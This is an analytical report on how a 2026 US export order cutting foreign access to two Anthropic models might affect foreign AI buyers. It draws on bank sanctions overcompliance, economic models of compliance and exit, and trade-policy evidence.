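# How unpredictable safety restrictions on AI affect foreign buyers: evidence from bank sanctions and the 2026 model export order

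## The question and the basic terms

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

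The order was a safety-motivated restriction, meaning a limit on who may use an AI model, justified by the harm its misuse could cause. The feared harm was cyberattack, since the strongest models can find and exploit flaws in software. Such limits may well keep dangerous tools away from some attackers, but they may also lead companies to turn away customers whom no rule excludes. Customers who have lost access, or fear losing it, may go to less careful suppliers. Banks have faced a similar problem under sanctions law for many years, and their record is the longest available guide to what AI companies and their foreign customers might do.

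### How foreign customers use AI models

The behaviour of an AI model depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. The model can therefore be taken away from a buyer later only if the developer has not handed over the weights.

With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. A customer in Frankfurt sends questions and receives answers over the internet, through a chat website, a programming interface that connects to the customer's own software, or a cloud platform such as Amazon's. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, points out that users register with an email address without stating their nationality, and that they can disguise their location with a cheap commercial service. Anthropic therefore could not simply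 remove foreign users.

Almost every country other than the United States and China gets its most capable AI in this way, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how dependent states might respond to the June order. The study also notes that buying through an intermediary gave no protection, because the legal duty fell on the supplier of the model. Businesses that used the two models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else.

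The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A foreign company can store a copy on its own machines, where no later order to the developer can affect it. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a hedge that no government of a producing country can switch off, and they advise states to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the hardware to run them. The hardware matters because a company that uses an open-weight model through somebody else's website depends on that website much as a Claude customer depends on Anthropic. But the hardware is expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill nearly three terabytes of memory. Open weights also create a safety risk, since whoever holds them can train the model's safeguards away.

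### Export controls, deemed exports and is-informed letters

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before giving a listed product, technology or service to foreign persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the source of most of the banking evidence. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) roughly distinguishes sanctions, which apply to the parties to a deal, from export controls, which apply mainly to the item but can also depend on who will receive it and for what purpose. Before 2026, export controls related to AI mostly covered hardware, and the few on software were narrow. The June order combined features of both regimes, since it named two products and barred nearly everyone in the world from receiving them.

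Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. So a German engineer in California on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, but a German colleague with a green card is not. This is awkward for employers, because a restriction can allow some members of a team to use a technology and forbid others. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

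It is unsettled whether these rules cover someone who only types questions into a model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they probably do not, because the user never sees the weights or the source code and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill in January extending the law to remote access. A company that has received a letter may not want to test the question.

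The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. According to BIS (2024), such a letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, how the bureau will review applications, and how to apply. A company that goes ahead without the licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards public restrictions, and calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

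A rule can be uncertain because it is vague, so that a company does not know what it forbids, or because it is volatile, so that a company knows what it forbids today but not what it will forbid next month. The same BIS guidance describes another instrument, the "red flag" letter, that is a good example of vagueness. It warns a company that a customer may have diverted goods and leaves the company to investigate and decide whether the suspicion still holds, with harsher treatment if it proceeds without resolving the matter. An is-informed letter can be quite precise about what the recipient must do, but it is volatile. The law firm HSF Kramer warned that growing use of such company-specific letters leaves requirements open to sudden reversal. Banks under sanctions have mostly complained of vagueness, while foreign buyers of AI seem to have more to fear from volatility, so evidence from the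 banks does not necessarily apply to the buyers.

### Restrictions that developers impose themselves

AI companies also impose restrictions for safety reasons. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Anthropic knowingly set these classifiers to refuse some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

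Anthropic's safety margin partly resembles a cautious bank's overcompliance, which means refusing or stopping more business than a rule requires to avoid the risk of breaking it. But the margin was based on a judgement about danger, not on a law. For a customer, the practical difference between a developer's limit and the June order is timing. A developer's limit usually comes with the product, so the customer can decide whether to build on it. The June order came three days after launch, in a letter that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no specific details of the security concern.

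Some restrictions come from both the company and the government. While the order was in force, Anthropic worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique that had caused the alarm but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. A foreign programmer whose request this classifier refuses today is restricted directly by the company's safeguard and indirectly by the government's demand.

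### Three claims that need separate evidence

Several different things have to be true before an erratic order in Washington weakens AI safety, and it helps to consider them separately. Commentary on the June order may be right about its consequences, but it tends to move to them quickly. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, wrote that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources", and went on to discuss China's cheap open-weight models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* was more cautious, saying that countries that fear a cut-off may turn elsewhere, probably to Chinese AI.

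The overcompliance claim, that uncertainty makes companies refuse more business than the law requires, has the best academic support. Gordon (2025) argues that sanctions rules combine significant ambiguity with heavy enforcement, so companies avoid risk altogether. Verdier (2023), in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, lists more motives: uncertainty about the law, about enforcement, about which country's rules apply and about whether sanctions will widen, as well as compliance costs and worries about reputation. Companies would still have the last two motives if the rules were perfectly clear. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on the problem named the cost of anti-money-laundering checks as a key factor, according to the community bankers' association in ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023). So a bank's refusal of lawful business doesn't by itself show that uncertainty was the reason.

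Excessive refusals are also hard to measure, because calling a refusal excessive requires knowing what the law required, and nobody quite knows that where the law is unclear. The best tests are therefore cases in which a government changed the rules and outsiders could see whether companies followed. Iran after 2016 and Syria after 2025 are such cases, because governments eased sanctions there. The large fines on banks test the opposite change, harsher enforcement. The AI cases are banks in Hong Kong and US defence contractors that stopped using Claude.

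The exit claim is that uncertainty makes foreign buyers hedge or switch. Buyers hedge when they keep a second supplier or a stored open-weight model ready while still using their first supplier, and they switch when they move their main work elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "Coercion invites exit" and add that repeated coercion speeds it up. This claim does not depend on the one about overcompliance. Buyers might leave because of the order itself, even if every company had done only what it required. They might also stay despite gross overcompliance if nobody else sells anything as good. Foreign buyers of satellites, AI chips and office software have faced this choice before, and purchases after June 2026 are the direct test.

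The influence claim is that buyers who switch go to less careful providers, and that safety-focused labs lose leverage as a result. A safety-focused lab here means a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities, publishes the results and limits release accordingly, whatever it claims about itself. Leverage is its ability to influence rivals, customers and governments through its market position and technical lead. Anthropic's attempt in June to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is an example of using leverage. A lab with no customers would presumably struggle to get those companies to take part.

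Of the three claims, this one depends on the most conditions. Many buyers must switch, they must choose suppliers who actually take less care, and they must matter enough that the lab's standing suffers when they leave. A customer who moves from Anthropic to another developer with similar testing reduces Anthropic's revenue but may not make AI any less safe, and a customer who only hedges barely affects that revenue. Evidence for the claim has to come from tests of the alternative models and from what happened to the labs' revenue and political access.

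### Who in banking corresponds to whom in AI

The main difficulty in using the banking record is that a bank refuses customers, whereas a foreign buyer of AI is the customer. The bank's closest counterpart is the AI provider, or the employer that blocks a tool for its own staff, and the buyer's counterpart is the client who has lost a bank account. The fact that banks cut off whole countries after large fines therefore does not show that foreign companies will cut off American AI.

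| | Banking | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | The Treasury and bank regulators | The Commerce Department, or the developer itself |
| Who fears the penalty and refuses | The bank | The AI provider, or an employer that blocks a tool |
| Who loses access | The client | The foreign buyer, or the employee |
| Where that party may go | Another bank, or channels outside the regulated system | Another provider, or an open-weight model |

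De-risking is when a bank closes whole groups of accounts or stops serving whole countries instead of judging each customer's risk. In this report's comparison, providers and employers might do the same. There is some dispute about the term's scope. A Just Security article on the Treasury's de-risking strategy notes that the statute requiring the strategy also counts a bank's refusal of a single customer, while the Treasury focuses mainly on wholesale decisions about broad categories. The Treasury's narrower definition is more useful here because it matches what an AI company would be doing if it blocked a whole country.

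Anthropic's shutdown in June is an unusual case by that standard. The order covered foreign nationals, but the company went further than required and cut off Americans too, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to tell the two groups apart. A perfectly clear order on the same terms would have had the same result. Banks must identify their clients by law, so they could sort them, at some expense. An AI provider that knows only an email address has less precise options, which suggests that providers may cut off too many people even when they have no doubt about what the law requires.

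But banks have more incentive than AI developers to turn customers away. A bank that closes the accounts of a few small charities loses little income and avoids the risk of an enormous fine. AI developers draw a growing share of their revenue from abroad, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so they have good commercial reasons to keep serving foreigners unless forced to stop. Employers' incentives are closer to those of banks. A company that bans one AI tool has fewer legal worries and can usually let its staff use another.

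One finding about bank clients bears directly on the influence claim. The Treasury concluded that de-risking pushes financial activity out of the regulated system, where it is harder to monitor. The AI equivalent would be a buyer who loses a closely monitored model and downloads one that nobody monitors. But bank clients mostly leave after a bank has refused them, whereas an AI buyer can leave beforehand, after seeing what happened to another buyer. Banking offers little evidence about such early departures, so that evidence has to come from the cases of satellites, chips and office software.

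## Why unclear rules make sellers refuse too much and buyers look elsewhere

Sellers who do not know exactly what a rule forbids must decide how cautious to be, and buyers who do not know whether next month's rule will cut them off must decide whether to stay with those sellers. Economists have fairly simple models of both decisions. This section works through them with numbers because more uncertainty does not always make sellers more cautious, and lifting a restriction does not always bring customers back. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI companies.

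### How much caution a seller chooses

The seller's problem is an old one in the economics of law. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) explains it to lawyers, and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the mathematics, which they published in final form in 1986. They asked what a company does when the law requires "reasonable" behaviour and nobody knows in advance where a court will draw the line. They showed that the effects of mistakes in the two directions generally don't cancel out, even when courts are right on average and equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

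Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, illustrates the effect of unclear rules with a driver who must keep to a reasonable speed. Suppose that slowing down a little would cost the driver $4 in lost time and reduce the expected harm to other people by $6. If courts would make the driver pay only half the time, the reduction is worth only $3 to the driver, which is not enough to justify slowing down. But slowing down also lowers the chance that a court will find against the driver. A driver who loses in court pays for the whole accident, including harm that would have happened at a lawful speed, so even a small drop in that chance can be worth a lot. The first effect leads to too little care and the second to too much. Schwartz judges that the second is usually stronger unless courts' opinions differ enormously.

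The second effect is easiest to see when the penalty is a fixed sum, a special case that Calfee and Craswell also consider. Let x be the amount of caution a company takes. For an AI provider, this might mean the number of checks on each customer or the share of doubtful requests it refuses. Each unit costs k, in staff time and lost business. F(x) is the chance that the authorities will judge x to be enough, and D is the penalty if they don't. The company chooses x to minimise

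kx + D(1 − F(x)).

One more unit of caution costs k and reduces the expected penalty by D·f(x), where f(x) is the rate at which F rises at that point. The company adds caution until the two are equal, which means f(x) = k/D. If its beliefs about the standard follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean s and spread σ, then

f(x) = (1/(σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − s)²/(2σ²)).

Setting this equal to k/D and taking logarithms gives (x − s)² = 2σ² ln(D/(kσ√(2π))). The equation has two solutions, but costs peak at the one below s. So the best choice is the one above it:

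x* = s + σ√(2 ln(D/(kσ√(2π)))).

For example, a company might face a penalty of 1,000, pay 1 for each unit of caution, and expect the standard to be 100 units on average. If the rule were perfectly clear, the company would choose exactly 100 units and never pay a penalty.

| Spread of beliefs (σ) | Caution chosen (x*) | Chance of a penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 127 | 0.3% | 130 |
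| 50 | 202 | 2% | 223 |
| 100 | 266 | 5% | 314 |
| 200 | 335 | 12% | 455 |
| 400 | 0 | 60% | 599 |

At a spread of 50, the company overcomplies, taking twice as much caution as it thinks the law probably requires. The penalty is a thousand times the cost of one unit of caution, so covering even fairly unlikely interpretations of the rule is cheap by comparison. As the spread grows, equally unlikely interpretations become stricter, and the company needs more caution to cover them.

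The same widening eventually removes the reason for caution. When beliefs spread over a large range, each unit of caution covers only a small share of the possibilities. The most that one unit can take off the expected penalty is about 40 at a spread of 10, 8 at a spread of 50, and 0.997 at a spread of 400. The last figure is slightly less than the unit costs, so no amount of caution is worth its cost and the company might as well take none. In this example, caution peaks at about 342, at a spread of roughly 242, and drops to nothing at a spread just under 400.

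The collapse is doubtful because, at a spread of 400, the normal curve implies a 40% chance that no caution at all would satisfy the authorities, and few lawyers would say that about a real rule. Raskolnikov (2017) makes this complaint about some of Calfee and Craswell's simulations in *Probabilistic Compliance*, and proposes that a sensible curve should start close to zero for a company that makes no effort. Only the first two rows of the table pass that test. Raskolnikov's own examples pass it and still show caution rising and then falling, but mildly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best level of effort goes from 0.55 to 0.60 and back to 0.58 as the law gets less certain. The theory therefore predicts that moderate vagueness makes real companies too cautious, and that companies that give up on compliance because the rules are hopeless are probably rare.

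Raskolnikov also found that in nearly all of the simulations, greater uncertainty lowers the chance that the company's position will survive a challenge, even though the company spends more on caution. The attention to caution had hidden this effect. The table shows the same pattern, since the company with 335 units is forty times as likely to pay a penalty as the company with 127. Vague rules may frighten people into behaving more carefully, as some regulators who favor them believe, and still leave more people in violation.

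This also explains why companies care so much about clarity. With a spread of 50 around an expected standard of 100, the total cost is 223. A perfectly clear rule that was twice as strict, requiring 200, would cost only 200. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large companies will accept less favourable rules for this sort of reason, as long as the rules are clear. In a poll of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions that Raskolnikov cites, three-quarters said they would support paying more tax in exchange for clearer guidance.

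### From caution to leaving the market

The model so far assumes that the company keeps its doubtful customers. Suppose instead that it can drop them, and that they bring in 200 a year. At a spread of 10, serving them safely costs 130, so the company keeps them. At a spread of 50, serving them costs 223, so it drops them all, including the many it could legally have served. This is de-risking, and it can happen without any change in what the rule requires. Customers who bring in 500 a year would keep their access even at a spread of 200, which suggests that small markets and small clients lose access first.

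Verdier writes that under sanctions, a company can pay for legal advice or ask the Treasury about a valuable deal, but for everything else it has to rely on rough proxies for risk, such as the other party's nationality or location. An AI provider would probably have to use even cruder proxies.

The argument depends on how the penalty is calculated. Schwartz reports an objection by two legal scholars, Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, who assume that a careless party pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. If ten feet is the sensible height but courts wrongly insist on eleven, the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for the harm from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet. That costs less than building higher, so the owner builds ten feet and is not overcautious. Calfee and Craswell reach the same conclusion for penalties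 that start at zero and rise gradually. In their model, overcompliance comes from the jump in the penalty when a company crosses the line.

Sanctions and export controls seem to have such a jump. Verdier gives the example of FedEx, which the Commerce Department fined for delivering packages of controlled goods to prohibited destinations. FedEx protested that it carries millions of packages a day and doesn't know what is in them. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the department could impose liability regardless of what the company knew. Verdier concludes that in some cases the only practical way to control the risk may be to leave the market. An AI provider that answers millions of requests from people whose nationality it doesn't know is in a rather similar position, if remote use counts as an export at all.

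Calfee and Craswell show that a risk-averse company will be even more cautious, because it will spend more to reduce the chance of a large loss. But their results also depend on the company being able to adjust its caution by degrees. Schwartz describes a second group of models in which a person can only obey or disobey. In these models, uncertainty weakens deterrence, because the risk of punishment despite obeying makes obeying less attractive and the chance of escaping punishment makes disobeying more attractive. Anthropic's choice in June was closer to obeying or disobeying than to adjusting by degrees, although it had a third option, switching the models off for everyone.

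### When a buyer leaves and when it comes back

Volatility is usually the problem for buyers, who can't be sure they will still have access in a year. A seller's overcompliance raises the risk of losing access just as a government order would, because either can cut the buyer off.

Suppose a foreign company uses a restricted supplier, meaning one whose government may order it to stop supplying. The supplier's model is worth $2m a year more to the company than the best alternative. A cutoff would cost $20m in disrupted work, and switching suppliers costs $3m in either direction. The discount rate is 10%, and the company expects the yearly chance of a cutoff, p, to stay constant.

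Staying is worth 2 − 20p a year, in millions of dollars, compared with using the alternative. This is zero when p is 10%. If switching were free, the company would leave above 10% and return below it. But a one-off cost of $3m at a 10% discount rate is equivalent to $0.3m a year for ever. So the company leaves only if staying loses more than $0.3m a year:

20p − 2 > 0.3, or p > 11.5%.

Once it has left, it returns only if going back would gain more than $0.3m a year:

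2 − 20p > 0.3, or p < 8.5%.

A company that puts the chance between 8.5% and 11.5% keeps doing whatever it was already doing. Suppose it thought the chance was 3% before an order, 12% just after, and 9% once the government had lifted the order. It would leave at 12% and stay away at 9%, although a company that had never left would stay at 9%. Economists call this hysteresis. A restriction can therefore have lasting effects even after the government has fully withdrawn it. Outsiders can test this prediction by looking at what happened when sanctions on Iran and Syria were eased.

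Two inputs to these thresholds matter a great deal for AI. The first is the restricted model's advantage over the alternative. If the alternative improves until that advantage is only $1m a year, the company leaves when the yearly chance of a cutoff rises above 6.5% and returns only when it falls below 3.5%. The company can therefore leave because a rival lab has caught up, even if political risk hasn't changed. The second is the length of the cutoff. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and a buyer that expects future interruptions to be equally short may estimate the loss at $4m instead of $20m. It would then leave only if the yearly chance exceeded 57.5%. But buyers don't know in advance how long an interruption will last, and a company that runs a hospital booking system on the model might lose most of the $20m in the first week.

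### Why a fallback usually beats leaving

Instead of leaving, the buyer can hedge by keeping a tested fallback. Suppose the fallback costs $0.6m a year and reduces the loss from a cutoff by $15m, from $20m to $5m. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 4% (0.6/15), far below the 11.5% at which the company would leave if it had no fallback.

| Yearly chance of a cutoff | Stay with no fallback | Stay with a fallback | Leave |
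|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| 15% | −1.0 | +0.65 | −0.3 |
| 40% | −6.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The figures are in millions of dollars a year, compared with having used the alternative all along. At a 15% chance of a cutoff, a company without a fallback should leave, but a company that can buy one should stay and hedge. With the fallback in place, leaving makes sense only above 34%. If these numbers are roughly right, most buyers alarmed by an erratic order will hedge, and only those who think a cutoff is quite likely or who see little advantage in the restricted model will switch.

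The fallback has to work when the company needs it, and at a 15% chance hedging beats leaving only if it cuts the loss to below about $11m. A company that has stored a model but never rebuilt its software to run on it probably does not have a $5m fallback. Hedging also makes later switching cheaper, because the company has already done part of the work of moving, so a supplier shouldn't take it as a sign of loyalty.

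### Waiting, and what the trade evidence adds

The thresholds above assume that the chance of a cutoff never changes. But buyers expect to learn more, which gives them a reason to delay. The theory of investment under uncertainty, mostly associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, holds that waiting has value when a decision is costly to reverse and new information is on its way.

Suppose that the chance of a cutoff is 12% this year, and that within a year new legislation will settle it permanently at either 4% or 20%, with equal probability. Under the simple rule, the company should leave, since 12% is above 11.5%. But staying for one more year has an expected cost of only $0.4m, and it avoids an unnecessary move if the chance falls to 4%. Leaving now costs $3m and, half the time, another $3m to come back. After discounting, waiting saves about $2.6m. So when buyers expect the uncertainty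 to be resolved, the range in which they do nothing is wider than 8.5% to 11.5%.

New customers stay away for the same reason. A company that has not yet built on the restricted model also faces a cost it can't recover, and it too can wait. A supplier may therefore lose more from customers who never sign up than from those who leave, and that loss is harder to see because it doesn't show up in counts of departing customers.

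The best measurement of this effect comes from trade. Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, studied the threat of higher US tariffs on Chinese exports in the 1990s. China had enjoyed normal US tariffs since 1980, but only on a temporary basis. After the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year on whether to revoke them. The House of Representatives passed a revocation bill three times, but it never became law. In 2000 the average tariff on Chinese goods was 4%, and revocation would have raised it to 31%. A toy company's chief executive told the Senate in 1996 that even conditions on renewal were "virtually synonymous with outright revocation". After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, its tariff treatment became permanent and the threat ended, though the tariffs its exporters paid hardly changed.

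The episode is useful because the threat of higher tariffs changed while the tariffs themselves did not. Handley and Limão found that Chinese exports to the United States grew faster between 2000 and 2005 in industries that had been threatened with larger tariff increases. They found the effect only in industries where exporting requires an upfront cost that a firm can't recover, as the theory of waiting predicts. The effect remained after they controlled for changes in American demand and Chinese supply. They estimate that ending the threat accounts for about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States over those five years, and that US consumers gained the equivalent of a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, attributed 22 to 30% of Chinese exports to the US after accession to the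 same cause.

In their model, only the possibility of worse treatment discourages exporters. If the tariff might fall but could not rise, the uncertainty would not affect exporters' decisions to enter the market. By analogy, the prospect of easier access to AI next year would not reassure a foreign buyer if access might also disappear.

The analogy is imperfect. A 31% tariff is a heavy cost, but a cutoff removes the product altogether, so the threat to AI buyers is more severe. But the Chinese exporters lived with annual votes for over a decade, and one order in June 2026 may have had less effect on expectations. The exporters also feared the government of the country they were selling to, while AI buyers fear the government of the country they are buying from. Most importantly, the study measures firms that held back from entering or expanding, so it is good evidence that uncertainty keeps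 newcomers out but weaker evidence that it drives existing customers away.

Trade research suggests that early figures may mislead. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) found that firms stockpile goods before a tariff increase they fear, so trade holds up for a while and may then fall sharply even if the increase never comes. Buyers can't stockpile access to a closed model. The nearest equivalent is storing an open-weight model, and a rush to download one as a hedge might look like switching. Trade also adjusts slowly. *Trade-Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl) cites studies in which the long-run response to freer trade is more than three times the short-run response. If AI buyers adjust at a similar pace, purchases in the first few months after June 2026 will understate the eventual effect.

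### What the models leave out

Both models assume that each company calculates its interests alone and cares only about money. The most obvious omission is reputation. Verdier cites a list of more than 1,200 companies that left Russia after it invaded Ukraine, many of which had no legal duty to leave. For AI buyers, reputation may instead discourage switching, since a European bank that moved to a Chinese model might have to justify the move to its clients. The $3m doesn't include this possible cost.

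Politics is also missing. The caution model takes the vagueness of the rule as given, but governments may choose it. A precise rule can show people how to evade it, and Verdier thinks officials may reasonably accept some overcompliance in order to catch them. Verdier also raises the possibility that agencies respond to lawyers and consultants who earn more when rules are vague. On the buyer's side, the chance of a cutoff depends on relations between governments, so it probably rises for every company in a country at once. A government may also tell its own agencies to leave a supplier for reasons that have nothing to do with the $2m a year.

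Sellers can also push each other further from what the law requires by copying one another. Suppose that every seller in the first example chooses 127 units of caution, and that regulators come to see 127 as normal. The expected standard is then 127, and each seller's best choice rises to 154, although the law has not changed. Buyers can influence each other too. If many companies move to the same alternative, it will attract more engineers and better software, which narrows the gap that kept other companies from switching.

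Legal advice counteracts overcompliance. Raskolnikov argues that lawyers gradually converge on a shared reading of a vague rule, and that clients press them to approve cheaper and cheaper ways of meeting it. Overcompliance with a vague but stable rule should therefore fade over the years, unless the government clarifies the rule or reminds everyone that it is still uncertain. This presumably takes time, and lawyers have little of it when officials can issue and withdraw company-specific letters within weeks.

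Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was almost no evidence on how often courts misapply standards or how people respond to those errors. There is now more evidence on sanctions, because the United States has since fined many of the world's largest banks, and researchers could see which customers the banks dropped afterwards.

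## Banks after the large sanctions fines

Many of the fines on foreign banks were for moving US dollars. A bank in Paris and a bank in Khartoum usually hold no accounts with each other, so a dollar payment between their customers passes through a New York bank that holds deposits for at least one of them. A bank that holds deposits and makes international payments for other banks is called a correspondent bank. A few banks dominate this business. The five largest American banks hold 92% of all US trade finance claims (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, *Broken Relationships*, 2023). A foreign bank that loses its New York correspondent therefore has few alternatives.

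### How US sanctions reach foreign banks

US sanctions mainly bind Americans and people in the United States, so the New York bank breaks the law if it handles a forbidden payment. The statute behind most sanctions also makes it unlawful to "cause" a violation. Verdier explains that US authorities have used that word to fine the foreign banks that sent the payment instructions. Some of these banks had deleted the names of sanctioned countries or customers from their messages, which bankers call stripping. They argued that their staff had already checked that the payments were lawful, and that deleting the names only avoided a pointless delay in the New York bank's automatic filter. The authorities rejected this argument, and many banks paid large fines. Verdier concludes that a company that tries to go exactly as far as the law allows can end up looking like an evader.

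The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, can fine a company without showing that it knew it was breaking the rules. These civil penalties can exceed $300,000 per violation, according to *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (Turner, 2025), a sanctions lawyer's chapter in a volume edited by Joy Gordon. In 2016 PanAmerican Seed, an Illinois company, paid $4.32m for exporting flower seeds to Iranian distributors. OFAC said the exports would probably have qualified for a licence, but the company hadn't asked for one.

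Secondary sanctions apply to foreign companies whose business has no connection with the United States. The government tells Americans to stop dealing with such a company rather than prosecuting it, and an international bank could lose access to dollars as a result. Turner notes that these sanctions cover a fairly narrow range of transactions and that the government rarely uses them to the full. For example, a 2020 law allows the government to cut off foreign banks that do significant business with sanctioned Hong Kong officials. By November 2024 the Treasury had not named any bank under it, but most Hong Kong banks refused to serve the officials, and the city's former chief executive complained of having to rely on cash.

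Settlements add obligations that no statute contains. When HSBC settled a money-laundering and sanctions case in 2012, it promised to use OFAC's lists to screen customers "in all jurisdictions, in all currencies", including at affiliates that US sanctions did not directly bind. Turner reports that some other settlements barred banks from taking on new high-risk business. These terms make overcompliance harder to measure, because a bank that seems overly cautious in refusing lawful customers may be keeping a promise to a prosecutor.

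### The BNP Paribas fine

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas received a penalty of $8.9 billion for violating US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran, far above the previous record of $1.9 billion, set by HSBC. Borchert and colleagues note that BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for its legal costs. A large bank with good lawyers and full knowledge of its own conduct had therefore underestimated the penalty by a factor of eight, and other banks must have wondered how accurate their own estimates were.

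BNP Paribas's fine didn't raise the legal penalty for an honest mistake, because the bank was guilty of conspiracy, which means deliberate conduct. A careful bank that let through one forbidden payment still faced OFAC's civil penalties. But the stripping cases had shown that banks and prosecutors could disagree about which conduct was honest. The Justice Department also made clear in 2014 that it could bring a case in an American court over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system. According to Borchert and colleagues, banks had seen correspondent banking as a low-risk, low-margin business and came to see it as high-risk and low-margin. In the previous section's caution model, these changes amount to a higher penalty and probably a wider spread of beliefs about the standard, both of which usually lead a company to refuse more.

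### One payment to Afghanistan

After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, US sanctions applied to the Taliban but not to the whole country or its government. Aid groups still found that banks would not transfer their money. Turner describes how a bank handles a request from such a group. Suppose the group wants to send a lawful payment of $20,000 to Kabul for medical supplies.

1. The bank's risk system rates Afghanistan as high risk. Staff send the group long questionnaires and search public sources for information about it, which can take weeks or months.
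2. They consider whether terrorists could use the group to move money, because international standards treat some charities as vulnerable to this.
3. They ask the group to show that no member of the Taliban has a direct or indirect interest in its work. This is very hard to prove, since even a vehicle that a Taliban member might later use could count.
4. Software compares every name in the paperwork with lists of sanctioned people, and staff check possible matches by hand.
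5. The decision goes to senior managers, who may ask for a legal opinion. They know that even if they approve, the New York correspondent may stop the payment, ask its own questions and begin to regard their bank as risky. Regulators may take an interest, and the results of extra audits may affect the managers' own performance reviews. If the payment goes well, hardly anyone will notice. They refuse.

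Nobody has decided that the payment is illegal. The bank may have refused simply because the checks cost too much. Suppose it would earn $1,000 a year from the group and its compliance staff cost $75 an hour. Forty hours of checks would cost $3,000, so the bank would lose money in the first year even with no chance of a fine. But the checks take forty hours largely because nobody knows how much proof about the Taliban is enough. If the bank could accept the group's own statement and finish in eight hours, the checks would cost $600 and the account would be profitable. These figures are invented, but they show how a bank can refuse a customer both because the account is unprofitable and because the rule is unclear.

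The Treasury tried to reduce the hours by issuing general licences, which permit a category of transactions without an application, within weeks of the takeover and again in December 2021. According to some reports that Turner cites, banks remained reluctant. In December 2022 OFAC added that banks could rely on the information they have in the ordinary course of business, unless they know or have reason to know that a payment falls outside the licence. Verdier expects this to help only a little, because a licence allows a bank to process a payment but doesn't oblige it to. Many aid payments are too small to be profitable after even moderate checks, so Verdier suggests governments might have to subsidise the checks.

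Banks also spread caution through their loan agreements. Turner reports that these often forbid the borrower to spend the money on any business involving a sanctions target, even where that business is legal, and that a borrower who objects usually has to accept the term or go without the loan. The borrower may then avoid customers it could lawfully serve, for fear of losing the loan.

### How many relationships ended

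The best counts come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and is unrelated to the Commerce Department bureau with the same initials. Three of its researchers, Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, used records from SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment messages, to count the banks that had sent or received messages for each pair of countries. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* reports that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018. Virtually every country lost some, and Latin America lost the most, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*.

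The number of correspondent banking relationships had fallen by about 25% in total by 2020, according to figures from a central bankers' committee quoted by WOCCU, the world association of credit unions. In 2020 alone, the number fell by 4% while the volume of cross-border payments rose by 2% and their value by 7%. Correspondent banks were therefore handling more money through fewer relationships. Large customers in rich countries could easily have missed the change.

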